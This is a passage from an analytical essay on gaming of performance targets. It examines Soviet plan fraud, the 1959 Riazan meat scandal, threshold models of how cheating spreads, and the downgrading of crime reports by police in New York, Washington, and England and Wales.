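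Both sides had little evidence and relied on a censored press and on interviews with émigrés, most of whom had held junior posts. The émigrés agreed that small deceptions were common and large ones rare. Managers often "prolonged the day" by counting the first output of the next month towards the current one. But a former ministry official told interviewers that "a serious person does not falsify report data", because everyone was checking all the time.

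### Twenty years of cases

Harrison used two sets of records from the Soviet archives. In July 1946 the government issued a secret decree against pripiski, and courts held 160 trials between that October and the following June. Officials summarised 59 of these in reports to Moscow. The other records come from the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. Most managers were party members. The commission's files contain 101 investigations of plan fraud between 1943 and 1962, and investigators upheld the complaint in 88 of them.

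The frauds were large. False output averaged 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the party cases, although this figure is available for only 10 trials and 29 party cases. The average loss to the state was about 124,000 rubles in the trials and nearly 1.7 million in the party cases, when the average monthly wage was between 570 and 1,000 rubles.

Harrison sorted the party cases by the year of the fraud, not the year officials discovered it. His chart has peaks during the war, when the files begin, in 1952 and in 1960, with the highest in 1960. After each peak the number of cases fell to zero or close to it.

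A peak could mean that managers cheated more or that officials looked harder. In the crackdown of 1946–47, Russia held about 40 trials in the first month, then fewer each month. By June the Russian justice minister wanted to stop reporting because there were hardly any new cases.

Harrison thinks the peaks in the party files were waves of fraud rather than crackdowns. The commission's main job was to investigate, and leaders who wanted to make an example of people used the police and the courts. A crackdown also brings in smaller offences that officials used to ignore, so the average case should shrink as the number of cases grows. In the party files, however, each additional case in a year went with a rise of more than 10 percent in the value of a typical case. And in 1961 the commission apologised for having neglected warnings about false reports in agriculture, so it had not been looking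 hard for them.

This reasoning is less convincing for 1960, the highest peak. That autumn a huge fraud came to light in the province of Riazan. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) describes how the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then approved investigations in several other regions. Investigators in 1961 would naturally have started with the most recent annual reports, and any fraud they found there would count towards 1960. They were also looking for large frauds like Riazan's, so the number of cases and their average value could have risen together. The wartime peak is also doubtful, because the files start in 1943 and cannot show whether fraud had risen before then.

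Even if all three waves of large frauds were real, Nove may have been right about small ones. Harrison estimates that small frauds outnumbered the reported cases by at least a hundred to one. He relies partly on a review of scientific misconduct, in which 2 percent of scientists admitted to inventing data and 34 percent to lesser offences such as dropping inconvenient results. The comparison is loose, but it fits what the émigrés said. Minor padding was probably always widespread, and Harrison thinks it may not have varied much from year to year.

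### Four ways to fake a plan

Some managers met the plan from *hidden reserves*. A cotton farm in Uzbekistan overstated its yields in 1958 by using land it had not declared. Such managers needed no outside help, and Harrison found only five cases. In each, an insider had complained about other abuses, such as corruption, and the false report was discovered incidentally.

A more common method was to borrow from the next period. On 31 August 1943 a tank factory in Cheliabinsk, in the Urals, reported that it had met its August plan. It did not meet that plan until 15 September, and at the end of the month it still had 44 percent of the September plan to complete. The provincial party secretary told the director to catch up quietly by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported 100.3 percent for September, and four days later the minister congratulated the director on winning third prize in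 a national competition. The workers grumbled because they knew they had not earned the prize, and this probably gave the scheme away. Such borrowing moves reported output from one month to another but adds little to the total over a year, since the factory still has to deliver the missing tanks.

In *simple fraud*, the manager does not expect to make up the shortfall. At the end of 1960, city leaders in Cheliabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although the buildings lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roof. The same had happened in the two previous years, and repairs to the new housing from those years had cost 27 million rubles.

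The most elaborate frauds were *joint ventures*, in which the buyer became a partner and local party leaders often acted as organisers. One version was the buy-back. In 1960 farms in Ukraine's Ovruch district sold the state 2,000 tons of potatoes that never left the farms. The state office paid them 340 rubles a ton, or 680,000 in all. In the spring the farms had no potatoes to deliver, so they bought the missing ones back at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton, or 1.4 million in all. On paper, the farms had met their plan and the office had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the normal margin, but the farms had lost 720,000 rubles and the towns expecting potatoes got none.

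The other version was the carousel, in which real goods were counted twice. In December 1958 Krasnyi Kholm, a district in Kalinin province, was about to miss its plan of 38.4 tons of dairy products. Officials told a dozen farm managers to pool their cash and send agents to buy dairy products from shops and depots in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The agents came back with 1.5 tons, which the farms sold to the state as their own.

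| Type of fraud | Party cases | Share in agriculture | False output as a share of a year's plan (number of cases with a figure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reserves | 5 | 20% | 3% (1) |
| Borrowing from the next period | 21 | 0% | 7% (12) |
| Simple fraud | 15 | 20% | 17% (4) |
| Joint ventures | 23 | 96% | 18% (9) |
| Unclear | 31 | 19% | 8% (4) |

Some cases involved more than one type, so the numbers add up to more than 88.

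The mix of methods changed from wave to wave. In 1943–44 nearly all the cases involved borrowing from the next period. Between 1947 and 1952 hidden reserves, simple fraud and the first joint ventures also appeared. Between 1957 and 1961 joint ventures became widespread and crowded out the other types.

At least part of this change in the mix may be due to pressure moving from factories to farms, although it also looks like the series of fashions one would expect if managers were copying each other. The most urgent demands fell on arms factories during the war and on farms at the end of the 1950s. All but one of the joint ventures were in agriculture, and none of the borrowing was. A farm cannot report a harvest as complete and then finish it in the first two weeks of the next month, so its managers needed other methods.

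Joint ventures were also harder to keep secret because they involved more people, more than 12 on average compared with five or fewer for the other types. So if managers had switched to joint ventures without cheating more than before, investigators would probably still have received more complaints.

### Why Harrison turns to copying

In the proportional model, managers ignore one another, so waves of fraud should follow waves of harder plans or bad luck, such as poor harvests. Harrison finds no obvious such triggers in economic conditions. Soviet growth became steadier in the 1950s than ever before, yet fraud reached its highest peak at the end of that decade.

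He suggests that managers watched each other instead, because a neighbour's experience helped them judge how dangerous padding was, which was otherwise hard to know. Four out of five party cases ended in a transfer or a lighter penalty, and the penalty had no relation to the size of the fraud. But in 1946 a manager could be sentenced to death for the same offence.

Harrison draws on a model of herd behaviour that the economist Abhijit Banerjee published in 1992. Suppose a farm chairman privately thinks that padding reports is too risky, but sees two neighbours do it and collect their bonuses. The chairman concludes that they probably have better information and joins in. A fourth chairman sees three people padding and finds this even more convincing, although the third was only copying the first two. The whole herd is relying on what two people believed, so one well-publicised arrest may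 make everyone stop. This could explain why fraud rose so fast and then almost vanished.

Steady growth may have helped gaming spread. Harrison suspects that in the 1950s planners became more willing to believe good news, and managers worried less that a sudden shortage would expose them. He compares the result to a bubble in a financial market.

His evidence that managers copied one another is mostly indirect. He cites research on American cities, where crime rates differ much more than local conditions do, and a study of Harvard business students in which about a third took their moral standards from those around them. His case against pressure also has a weakness, because steady economic growth is little evidence of how demanding the plans were. Khrushchev launched a very ambitious seven-year plan in 1959, while the economy was calm, and the highest peak came a year later.

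In his later encyclopedia entry, Harrison writes that Shenfield "was on the right track" because fraud came in waves. The waves are evidence against equal cheating, at least for large frauds. But Shenfield's idea was that fraud rises with the strain of the plan, and testing that would require comparing the waves with some measure of strain. The wave that peaked in 1952 is the most promising evidence for copying because it did not coincide with a war or a famous campaign. However, this evidence comes from a small number of files, since there were fewer than five party cases a year on average over the whole period.

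### Thresholds

Copying can also produce a sudden outbreak when everyone knows the risks. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) uses the example of a riot. The risk of arrest falls as more people join, so each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must be rioting before that person will join. Managers are in a similar position if they feel safer padding their reports when others do.

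Suppose each of 100 managers has a threshold, the number of others who must cheat before he does, and the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The manager with threshold 0 cheats regardless of the others. One cheat is enough for the manager with threshold 1, two are enough for the manager with threshold 2, and in the end all 100 cheat. If the manager with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first manager would still cheat, but nobody would follow. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51. An inspector who saw the results would probably conclude that the first group was corrupt and the second honest, although they are almost identical.

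In general, let F(x) be the share of managers whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r of them cheat this month, a share F(r) will cheat next month. Cheating stops spreading once F(r) = r. In the second group, 1 percent cheat and only 1 percent have a threshold of 1 percent or lower, so the share who cheat stays at 1 percent.

The same thing can happen with more realistic thresholds. Granovetter tried a bell curve of thresholds with an average of 25 and varied the standard deviation. Up to a standard deviation of about 12.2, no more than about six people out of 100 joined, but just above that nearly everyone did.

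Pressure still matters in this model, but its effect is uneven. Suppose the managers with thresholds 1, 2 and 3 are more cautious and have a threshold of 4, so only one manager cheats. The ministry then raises the bonus in three equal steps, each of which lowers everyone's threshold by one. After the first two steps, there is still only one cheat. After the third, four managers are willing to cheat once one other manager has, and cheating spreads from them to all 100. Bonuses would therefore appear to have no effect on fraud in a study of only the first two increases, and an enormous effect in a study of only the third.

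Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical point, in which people acted against their own thresholds about 3 percent of the time on average. If the behavior is cheating, then without such errors it would have reached nearly everyone in a quarter of the groups and stalled in the rest. With them, it spread to virtually everyone within 25 rounds, because sooner or later somebody filled the gap in thresholds by accident. Groups of ten remained hard to predict. In a large group, then, cheating may eventually break out without a trigger.

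Neither of these papers tests the model on real frauds, and Harrison's files don't contain enough information to work out any manager's threshold. Soviet fraud also differed from a riot in that having more participants made it safer only up to a point. One province could meet its plan by buying meat from its neighbours, but if every province tried this at once, there would not be enough meat and the shops would be empty.

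### The Riazan affair

Riazan was a farming province south-east of Moscow with about 1.5 million inhabitants. Its most powerful official was the party's first secretary, Aleksei Larionov. Khrushchev wanted the Soviet Union to catch up with the United States in meat consumption, which required national meat deliveries to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million within a few years.

Riazan had delivered 48,400 tons in 1958, and its quota for 1959 was 51,000. On 30 December 1958 the province's party conference promised 75,000. A few days later one of Khrushchev's trusted officials arrived and asked the province to double that to 150,000, supposedly at Khrushchev's request. Larionov agreed. The promise was soon on the front page of *Pravda*, the party's newspaper, and Khrushchev had publicly staked his reputation on it.

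In December 1959 Riazan announced that it had delivered 150,000 tons. Investigators later found that the true figure was about 60,000. Gorlizki describes how officials made up the rest.

- They bought about 39,500 tons in other provinces and even in Moscow shops, at a cost of 237 million rubles. This was legal, though it added nothing to the country's supply.
- They counted 31,200 tons of "reassigned" cattle. A new rule allowed farms to count underweight animals towards the plan and keep them for fattening. Officials counted some of these animals twice and invented others.
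- They obtained at least 16,800 tons through "non-goods transactions". Shops sold meat back to the farms on paper, and the farms delivered it to the state again, with false receipts. These were much the same as Harrison's carousels.

Adding the 60,000 real tons gives 147,500. If the 1958 figure was accurate, reported deliveries rose by 101,600 tons in a year while true deliveries rose by about 11,600, so only about one ton in nine of the reported increase was real.

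The higher target could explain a gap of this size without any copying. Cattle take time to raise, and Larionov's own deputies told him that they did not have the resources for 150,000 tons. If the most the province could honestly deliver in 1959 was 60,000 tons, the original promise of 75,000 would have required 15,000 tons of padding, and doubling the target raised that to 90,000, six times as much. The sharp rise in fraud in 1959 followed a sharp rise in pressure, so it was not a sudden outbreak.

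The deception began before 1959. Several officials dated its start to 1954, when Larionov promoted a man named Zenin to take charge of agriculture. In one of his first telephone calls, Zenin told the head of the party in the provincial capital to count three days of July's production in the June figures. Padding of milk deliveries spread over the next few years and seems to have peaked in 1956–57, when Riazan was competing to be the country's leading milk producer. One of Larionov's colleagues said the deception had really got out of hand in 1956. Nobody measured it at the time, so these dates rely on the memories of officials who had good reason to blame Zenin.

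In Riazan, each false success led to a higher target, which required more fraud. Khrushchev chose the province for the meat campaign partly because its reported milk yields had tripled, though much of that increase was false. Larionov then promised 200,000 tons of meat for 1960.

Exposure took much longer. In the spring of 1959 inspectors found false reporting on 11 state farms, but Larionov and two colleagues went to Moscow and had the investigation stopped. In October he had two statisticians recalled after they came to investigate 26,300 tons of meat that had appeared within ten days. The following April Aleksei Evtiukhin, a procurement office employee, wrote to Khrushchev that all the paperwork was in order and asked where the meat was. The local party secretary got more than 60 people to sign a statement calling Evtiukhin a liar. Larionov killed himself in September 1960, on the eve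 of his dismissal, and the affair became a public scandal in January 1961, about six and a half years after Zenin's telephone call.

### Riazan and Kirov

The higher target can explain the amount of fraud in Riazan, but not why some places used the riskiest methods more than others. Gorlizki compares Riazan with Kirov, another farming province. Its first secretary, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, was obsessed with beating Riazan and bullied his subordinates at least as much as Larionov did.

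| Tons of meat in 1959 | Riazan | Kirov |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deliveries | 150,000 | about 97,000 |
| Bought in | 39,500 | about 37,000 |
| "Reassigned" cattle | 31,200 | 3,100 |
| Non-goods transactions | 16,800 | under 1,000 |

Both provinces legally bought in similar amounts, but they differed in their use of methods that could get people into serious trouble. Gorlizki attributes this difference to trust, because a non-goods transaction needed farms, shops, accountants and procurement offices to back up the same false story. Larionov had kept his closest district secretaries for years and protected them, and 15 of the 18 in post in 1956 were still there in May 1960. Pcheliakov replaced 40 of his 42 district first secretaries in 1954–55 and as many again over the next four years, so people in his province could not count on each other to keep quiet.

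Within Riazan, too, fraud followed personal ties. The five districts with the most non-goods transactions accounted for 38 percent of the total, and the secretaries of all five belonged to Larionov's inner circle. Granovetter's model can allow for such ties. Suppose someone will act only if half the group does, and 48 people out of 100 have acted. If 15 of those 48 are among the person's 20 friends, and friends count double, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and the person joins in.

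Larionov seems to have understood how to start such a process. One district secretary described a meeting in October 1959 at which the districts had to commit to the full 150,000 tons. Larionov spoke to two loyal secretaries beforehand, then called on people by name at the meeting and asked whether they would fulfil the plan. The loyal secretaries promised to, and the others followed. Nobody asked how they would do it. But Larionov also threatened people who objected, so some of those who followed may have been obeying him more than copying their colleagues.

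The comparison between Riazan and Kirov has weaknesses. Kirov's most extreme targets, of 130,000 tons and then 180,000, were for 1960, so in 1959 its officials were probably under less pressure than those in Riazan. Gorlizki points out that non-goods transactions in Kirov came to no more than 895 tons even in the first half of 1960, when the pressure was at its greatest. But Riazan's officials had made their most desperate efforts in the last three months of the year, and Kirov never went through a comparable final quarter because the whole campaign was collapsing by the autumn of 1960. Two provinces are also a very small sample. In Granovetter's model, if groups of 100 are drawn at random from a population with evenly spread thresholds, about half will end up with one rioter or none, while others will have large riots. Chance of this kind could explain some of the difference between Riazan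 and Kirov.

Provinces certainly copied each other, but they most visibly copied each other's promises. Pcheliakov later admitted that it had been "hard to restrain myself" when Kostroma and Tula were each aiming for three times their plan. These promises were targets, so a province that copied them put its own officials under more pressure. A count of frauds by province therefore cannot separate the effects of copying and pressure.

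It is less clear that the methods spread from Riazan. The farms of Krasnyi Kholm were already selling shop-bought butter to the state in December 1958, before Riazan had promised 150,000 tons of meat. The authorities also created some of the loopholes. The government of the Russian republic issued the rule on underweight cattle in August 1959. On 1 November 1960 the government of Ukraine, which was 147,000 tons short of potatoes, allowed districts to meet the plan with certificates for potatoes that they would deliver in the spring. Eleven days later the leaders of Ovruch met their farm managers and arranged the sale of 2,000 tons. Officials could learn of such loopholes from their own government without copying a neighbour. But investigators also found similar schemes with milk and butter elsewhere in Ovruch's province, which the decision about potatoes does not explain. Some officials had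 either worked out how to use the method for other products or seen somebody else do it.

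## The view that gaming comes late: police crime statistics

On the third view, gaming is rare while honest improvements are easy and becomes common only when they run out or checks lapse. Officials in Riazan had no honest way to deliver 150,000 tons of meat, but many targets are easier to meet, at least at first. For example, a police force that has never mapped where crimes occur can start by sending patrols to the worst streets, which may lower recorded crime with less trouble than falsifying the figures.

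### Fewer honest gains or fewer checks

The proportional model can represent both causes. A lapse in checks lowers b, the difficulty and risk of lying, as practice with a new test did for teachers. In that example, the false part of the report rose from 10 units to 25. If honest improvement becomes three times as hard instead, a rises from 1 to 3 and the false part also reaches 25 units. If both changes happen, half of the report is false.

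The size of the misreporting therefore does not show what caused it, but the timing may. If gaming began because honest gains had run out, the audit measure should level off at about the time gaming takes hold. A lapse in checks, which can often be dated, can let gaming start while the real work is still going well.

Late gaming can also create a need for more gaming, because police commanders usually have to beat last year's figure. Suppose crime in a police precinct has stopped falling at 900 offences a year, but the commander must still report 5 percent fewer each year. The commander reports 855 in the first year, 812 in the second and 772 in the third, which means hiding 45 offences, then 88, then 128. The number of hidden offences almost triples in two years, even though true crime and the required percentage cut stay the same. Stopping is also hard, because a new commander who recorded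 everything in the fourth year would report 900 offences and seem to have let crime rise by 17 percent.

### Compstat

New York's police department introduced Compstat, short for "compare statistics", in 1994 under Commissioner William Bratton. Staff mapped crimes by computer, and senior officers questioned precinct commanders about their figures at regular meetings. The meetings concentrated on *index crimes*, the serious offences, such as robbery and burglary, that American police forces count for the FBI. *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (D.C. Office of the Inspector General, 2026) lists Compstat's four principles: accurate and timely information, rapid deployment, effective tactics, and follow-up that holds commanders to account. Other forces copied Compstat, and in a 2011 survey that Eterno and colleagues cite, 79 percent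 of the agencies that replied were using it.

The first principle conflicts with the last because commanders answer for the crime figures, and the officers who write and approve the crime reports work for those commanders. One officer who retired in 2002 recalled that commanders feared humiliation at the meetings, and that "otherwise ethical men were driven to cook the books on major crimes".

In New York, a crime enters the statistics when an officer fills in a complaint report and someone classifies the offence. *Downgrading* means choosing a less serious offence than the facts support. Retired officers gave Eterno and colleagues several examples. A commander might "suggest" that a burglary was a criminal trespass. A robbery was split into a larceny and an assault, which are both misdemeanours when recorded separately. Some thefts were recorded as "lost property", and in others officers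 understated the value of the goods to keep the theft below grand larceny. Much of this is hard to prove, because many incidents are borderline and an officer can always claim to have made a judgment.

Officers can also avoid writing a report at all. Adrian Schoolcraft, a New York officer, secretly taped roll calls at which supervisors told whole shifts not to take a robbery report unless the victim was willing to come back to the station house. This broke the department's rules, and an internal investigation later confirmed Schoolcraft's allegations. Auditors are less likely to discover an unrecorded crime than a downgraded one, because they have no report to check.

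### What retired officers knew

The New York police do not let outsiders read their crime reports, so Eterno and colleagues surveyed retired officers. In March 2012 they emailed 4,069 people who had registered on the department's website for retirees, and 1,962 replied. The researchers dropped 45 who had retired before 1981 and 147 who gave no usable retirement year, which left 1,770. The retirees said whether they personally knew of any crime reports changed to make the numbers look better, and rated various kinds of pressure on precinct staff from 1 (least) to 10 (most).

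| | Retired 1981–1993 | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of altered reports | 30.3% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Knew of five or more instances | 15% | 13% | 28% |
| Pressure to reduce index crime | 4.46 | 5.45 | 6.36 |
| Pressure to downgrade index crime | 3.77 | 4.16 | 5.63 |
| Pressure to report crime accurately | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.28 |

Between the officers who retired before Compstat and those who retired in its early years, pressure to reduce index crime rose by 0.99 points, and knowledge of altered reports rose by 4 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Pressure then rose by another 0.91 points, while knowledge of altered reports rose by another 21 percentage points. If gaming grew in proportion to the pressure to cut crime, the two increases in knowledge of altered reports should have been about equal.

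The pressure to report accurately may explain the difference. It rose when Compstat began, though the increase was barely significant, and then fell back to its earlier level. Commanders in the 1990s had to reduce crime and also felt some pressure to report it accurately. Their successors felt even more pressure to reduce crime but less to report it accurately. In the model, b would have risen in the 1990s and fallen afterwards.

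The evidence would also fit the explanation that police were running out of honest ways to reduce crime. Reported crime had already fallen by more than 60 percent by 2001, and Eterno and colleagues suggest that it became harder to keep the decline going. The city had also lost thousands of police officers since 2000. A retiree who left in 2010 wrote that Compstat "started out as a good thing and went bad". But the survey did not measure how hard it was to reduce crime honestly, so this explanation remains a guess, as Eterno and colleagues more or less admit.

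They also estimated the effect of each kind of pressure while holding constant the other kinds, the year of retirement and personal characteristics. Each extra point of pressure to reduce index crime raised the odds that an officer knew of altered reports by about 11 percent, and each extra point of pressure for accuracy lowered them by about 12 percent. Rank, race, gender and education made no significant difference. So pressure has its own effect regardless of when an officer served, but the effect is modest. An increase of 0.91 points would raise the odds by about 10 percent, while the actual odds more than doubled between officers who retired in 1994–2001 and those who retired later.

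Pressure to downgrade had the largest effect in this analysis, at 36 percent per point, but this is close to circular, because an officer who felt that pressure would very likely know of downgraded reports. Year of retirement had a separate effect, with each later year raising the odds by about 4 percent. Eterno and colleagues think this reflects a change in management culture, though the effect would also include anything else that changed over time.

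### Problems with the survey

Eterno and colleagues chose the three periods after looking at trends in the data, which tends to exaggerate the contrast between them. Some retirees were recalling events from decades earlier. Eterno and colleagues concede that "personal knowledge" could also include things an officer had heard from someone else. More than half of the people they emailed did not reply, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to do so. But everyone on the list had volunteered to help the department in emergencies, so the sample may have been biased in the department's favour.

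Overlapping careers are a bigger problem. The questionnaire told anyone who had retired in 1994 or later to count only what had happened since 1994, so an officer who retired in 1998 had about four years to learn of an altered report, while one who retired in 2007 had about thirteen. The figure for the latest retirees would therefore be higher than for those of the 1990s even if commanders had altered reports at a constant rate since 1994. Officers who had left before Compstat could count a whole career of perhaps twenty years.

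To see roughly how much this matters, suppose an officer has the same chance p of learning about an altered report in every year of service. After n years, the share of officers who know of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To match the survey's results, p would have to be about 2 percent a year before Compstat, 10 percent for those who retired in 1994–2001 and 6 percent for those who retired later. On these figures, gaming became several times more common as soon as Compstat arrived and then somewhat less common, which is nearly the opposite of what the percentages in the table suggest.

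The calculation is crude, because people forget, some retirees probably ignored the instruction, and an officer in a precinct where reports are often altered will see it year after year while others never do. But it shows that the survey can't establish that gaming came late, since the results would also fit gaming that began with the new pressure in 1994. The ratings of pressure are less affected, because an average rating doesn't automatically rise with each year of service, and the later decline in pressure for accuracy is the survey's best evidence for the view. Gaming was no secret by March 2004, when two police unions said in a joint statement that downgrading was "widely known" within the department.

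### How much of New York's fall in crime was real

The police department has defended its figures by pointing to its own audits, which found only one or two misclassified reports in every hundred. In January 2011 Commissioner Raymond Kelly appointed three former federal prosecutors to review the audit system. Their report, published in 2013, two years late, covered the system but not the crime reports themselves. It still described "egregious" errors that persisted in certain precincts even though supervisors there had reviewed the reports. Either the supervisors were not checking properly or, "in the worst light", they were complicit.

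Outsiders had even less chance to check. In 2005 Mark Pomerantz, the chairman of the mayor's own police corruption commission, asked to see the crime reports. The department refused, the mayor sided with it, and Pomerantz resigned.

Records that the police do not control suggest that most of the decline was real. The criminologist Franklin Zimring compared the police figures with the health department's count of killings and insurers' records of stolen cars, and all of them had fallen steeply since 1990. A precinct commander can't easily reclassify a killing as a lesser offence, and car owners who want compensation will report a theft to their insurer. The decline doesn't necessarily mean that policing improved, since crime was falling in many other cities too, but it does mean that Compstat's proxy had not collapsed. These checks provide little evidence about assaults and ordinary thefts,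 where officers have the most room for judgment.

Eterno and colleagues compare police figures for assault with hospital data. Emergency-room visits for assault in New York rose 90 percent, from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial decline. But the hospital figures look incomplete. They include only 224 visits for firearm assaults in 1999, a year in which the city had more than 600 murders, most of them shootings, and people wounded by gunfire normally far outnumber those killed. The rise to 514 such visits by 2006 may largely mean that hospitals had become better at recording the cause of an injury. The same could be true of the other assaults, so the hospital data give reason to suspect gaming but don't show how much there was.

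### Washington after its review unit closed

The Metropolitan Police Department in Washington, which had adopted elements of Compstat in 2002, used to have a Staff Review Unit that checked crime reports. Those checks lapsed at a known time. The unit's examiners compared the offence on each report with the officer's account of what had happened, and sent the report back if the two did not match. They worked outside the patrol command, so they did not answer to the commanders whose figures they were checking. One of the examiners had the final say in disputes.

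The department disbanded the unit around 2013, while moving to a new records system. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General found that the department had never replaced the unit, though two standing orders still assigned duties to it more than a decade later. In the department's current system, authorised users could change the offence on an approved report without a second approval and without notifying the officer who wrote it. The system logged every change, but nobody had the job of reading the logs.

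The earliest scheme on record dates from 2018. That April a captain was assigned to find "a solution for the theft problem, which was driving up the district's statistics", according to court records obtained by the Washington Free Beacon. The captain and a lieutenant proposed recording thefts as "taking property without right", an offence that the city's public crime report leaves out. The lieutenant acknowledged that they chose it for this reason. WUSA9 reported that in March 2019 another captain told Fourth District officers by email to use this offence for thefts of goods worth less than $25. A sergeant complained to internal affairs, which opened an investigation that year.

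Pamela Smith became police chief in 2023, when crime in the city was at a peak. In the autumn of 2025 the House Oversight Committee questioned eight district commanders, one of them suspended. The majority staff's report, *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), quotes a commander as saying that there had "always been pressure to keep crime down", but that the focus on statistics was new. Earlier chiefs held one crime briefing a week. Smith held five, and commanders testified that she berated them there in front of colleagues and transferred people who brought bad news.

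Smith also wanted to hear about serious crimes before anyone classified them. One commander described a shooting in which no one was hit. The commander considered it an assault with a dangerous weapon, but an executive assistant chief sent word that it was "endangerment with a firearm". The daily crime report covers nine offences, including assault with a dangerous weapon but not endangerment with a firearm. Another commander, on taking over a district, noticed reports of people who had come home to an open door and a missing television. Officers had recorded these as unlawful entry and theft instead of burglary.

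The committee's Democrats drew the opposite conclusion from the same eight interviews. *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (House Oversight Committee Democratic Staff, 2025) cites commanders who deny that anyone pressed them to downgrade offences. One said that hiding crimes would be foolish, because the chief would then send officers elsewhere. Another thought that most cases of endangerment with a firearm would previously have counted as unlawful discharge of a gun, a less serious offence. The report also cites a leaked draft in which federal prosecutors found only six misclassified endangerment cases, none of which should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon. The prosecutors did find ten aggravated assaults that should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon.

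The political stakes were high because President Trump had taken temporary control of the city's police in August 2025, saying crime was out of control. Both staffs selected their quotations, and the full transcripts were not public when they wrote. Still, their accounts conflict less than either side suggests. The commander who described the order about the shooting also said that crime really had fallen since 2023: "I've lived that." The commander who thought it foolish to hide crimes had also found the mislabelled burglaries.

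Later findings point mainly to thefts. The US attorney's office reviewed almost 6,000 reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. It concluded that a "significant number" of reports made crime look lower than it was, but charged nobody, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges*. In April 2026, the House Oversight Committee's *Letter to MPD Requesting Document* stated that the police department's own investigation had substantiated claims against people in leadership positions. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the investigation linked 19 officers to misconduct over crime data. One captain had downgraded 360 theft reports and blamed "extreme pressure and maltreatment from command staff". A former district commander had reclassified 157 offences, but said the aim was to make the records more accurate.

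The department put 13 officers on leave in May. Newsday (2026) reported that Interim Chief Jeffery Carroll, who had replaced Smith in December, declined to publish the internal report and said he had confidence in the crime figures. Newsday also reported that by late July two of the 13 had left the department and the other 11 were still on leave.

The captain's 360 thefts had been reclassified as "taking property without right", the same obscure offence that officers in the Fourth District had begun to use in 2018. So Smith did not introduce the trick, though her pressure may have led more people to use it. Witnesses also told federal investigators that crimes had been deliberately downgraded "for years", according to Fox 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'*.

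Washington under Smith does not fit the idea that gaming comes late very well, because honest gains had not run out. All eight commanders said that crime had dropped sharply since 2023, and the Democratic staff also cite emergency-room admissions and gunshot sensors. Those two sources are independent of the police but cover violence, not theft. The Democratic staff cite FBI figures too, but these are less independent because most of them come from the same police department, though under different definitions. The 2018 scheme fits the idea somewhat better, since officers had apparently failed to bring theft figures down in other ways.

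The lapse of checks is a better explanation, but it can't account for the timing by itself. Five years passed between the end of the review unit and the first known scheme, and another five before Smith took over. Downgrading may well have begun before the first known scheme, since the people most likely to notice it were gone, or it may have been common even while the unit existed. Nobody has published a yearly count of downgraded reports.

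For a report published in July 2026, the inspector general's staff examined the department's controls from 2015 to 2025 and found a "prolonged, systemic breakdown", but they did not set out to judge whether past figures were accurate. Some department staff told them that supervisors had influenced crime classifications to match the trends the supervisors expected or wanted.

The police department agreed to all five of the inspectors' recommendations and is setting up a new review branch, but it refused one element, comparing emergency calls with the crime reports that follow them. It said that operators are not trained in the criminal code and that an officer at the scene will often reach a different conclusion. The inspectors replied that they wanted to find crimes that were called in but never recorded, not to treat such differences as errors. In August 2025, a supervisor had ordered a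 single record for three calls, thinking they concerned one event, and the police corrected it to three burglaries only because a dispatcher asked. Regularly comparing calls with reports would come close to an audit measure for unrecorded crime. The new branch will not have such a measure if it reads only reports.

### England and Wales

England and Wales have had an audit measure for crime since the early 1980s, the Crime Survey for England and Wales. It asks a large sample of people which crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police, and no police officer's career depends on the answers.

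In 2002 police forces adopted a common standard that required them to record a reported crime unless there was credible evidence that it had not happened. Until 2007 the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, checked whether they complied. Police records and the survey moved more or less together in those years, but the Office for National Statistics reported in 2013 that they had since diverged. Between 2006–07 and 2011–12, the types of crime that both measures cover fell by about a third in police records but by only about a sixth in the survey. The gap was about 16 percentage points, or an average of roughly three a year.

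A lapse of checks would be expected to produce this pattern, and the statisticians named weaker compliance with the standard as a likely cause. Honest gains had not run out, since the survey still showed crime falling. Rising pressure is not an obvious explanation either, because the drift continued after the government abolished its remaining national police targets in 2010, although many forces kept their own targets.

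Police officers exposed the gaming in late 2013, when they told a parliamentary committee how forces avoided recording crimes. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the "National Statistics" label, its mark of quality, from police crime figures. That November the national police inspectorate estimated that forces failed to record 19 percent of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was about a third for violence and about a quarter for sexual offences. Inspectors heard of pressure in some forces to keep the numbers down, but they also blamed poor training, weak supervision and heavy workloads. Some of the under-recording was therefore not gaming, and nobody has worked out how much.

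Regular inspections resumed after the scandal, and by the early 2020s inspectors estimated that forces were recording more than 90 percent of reported crimes. Recorded violence more than doubled in the five years after 2014, mainly because forces were recording more of what victims told them and counting some additional offences. There was no comparable rise in the survey. A review by the statistics regulator in 2024 found that recording had improved considerably, but the police figures had not regained the label they lost ten years earlier.

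## Whether pressure or opportunity decides when gaming starts

Police in England and Wales recorded crime more fully after inspections resumed, which suggests that gaming depends on opportunity. It also seems to depend on pressure, since gaming in Riazan grew as the meat target rose. A small change to the proportional model shows how either pressure or opportunity can trigger gaming, and why it may start gradually in one place and suddenly in another.

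### The cost of the first lie

In that model everyone lies a little, because a tiny lie has almost no downside. But many loopholes require preparation. Someone has to write the software, find an accomplice or get hold of the answer sheets before they can falsify anything. The punishment for a small fraud may also be much the same as for a large one.

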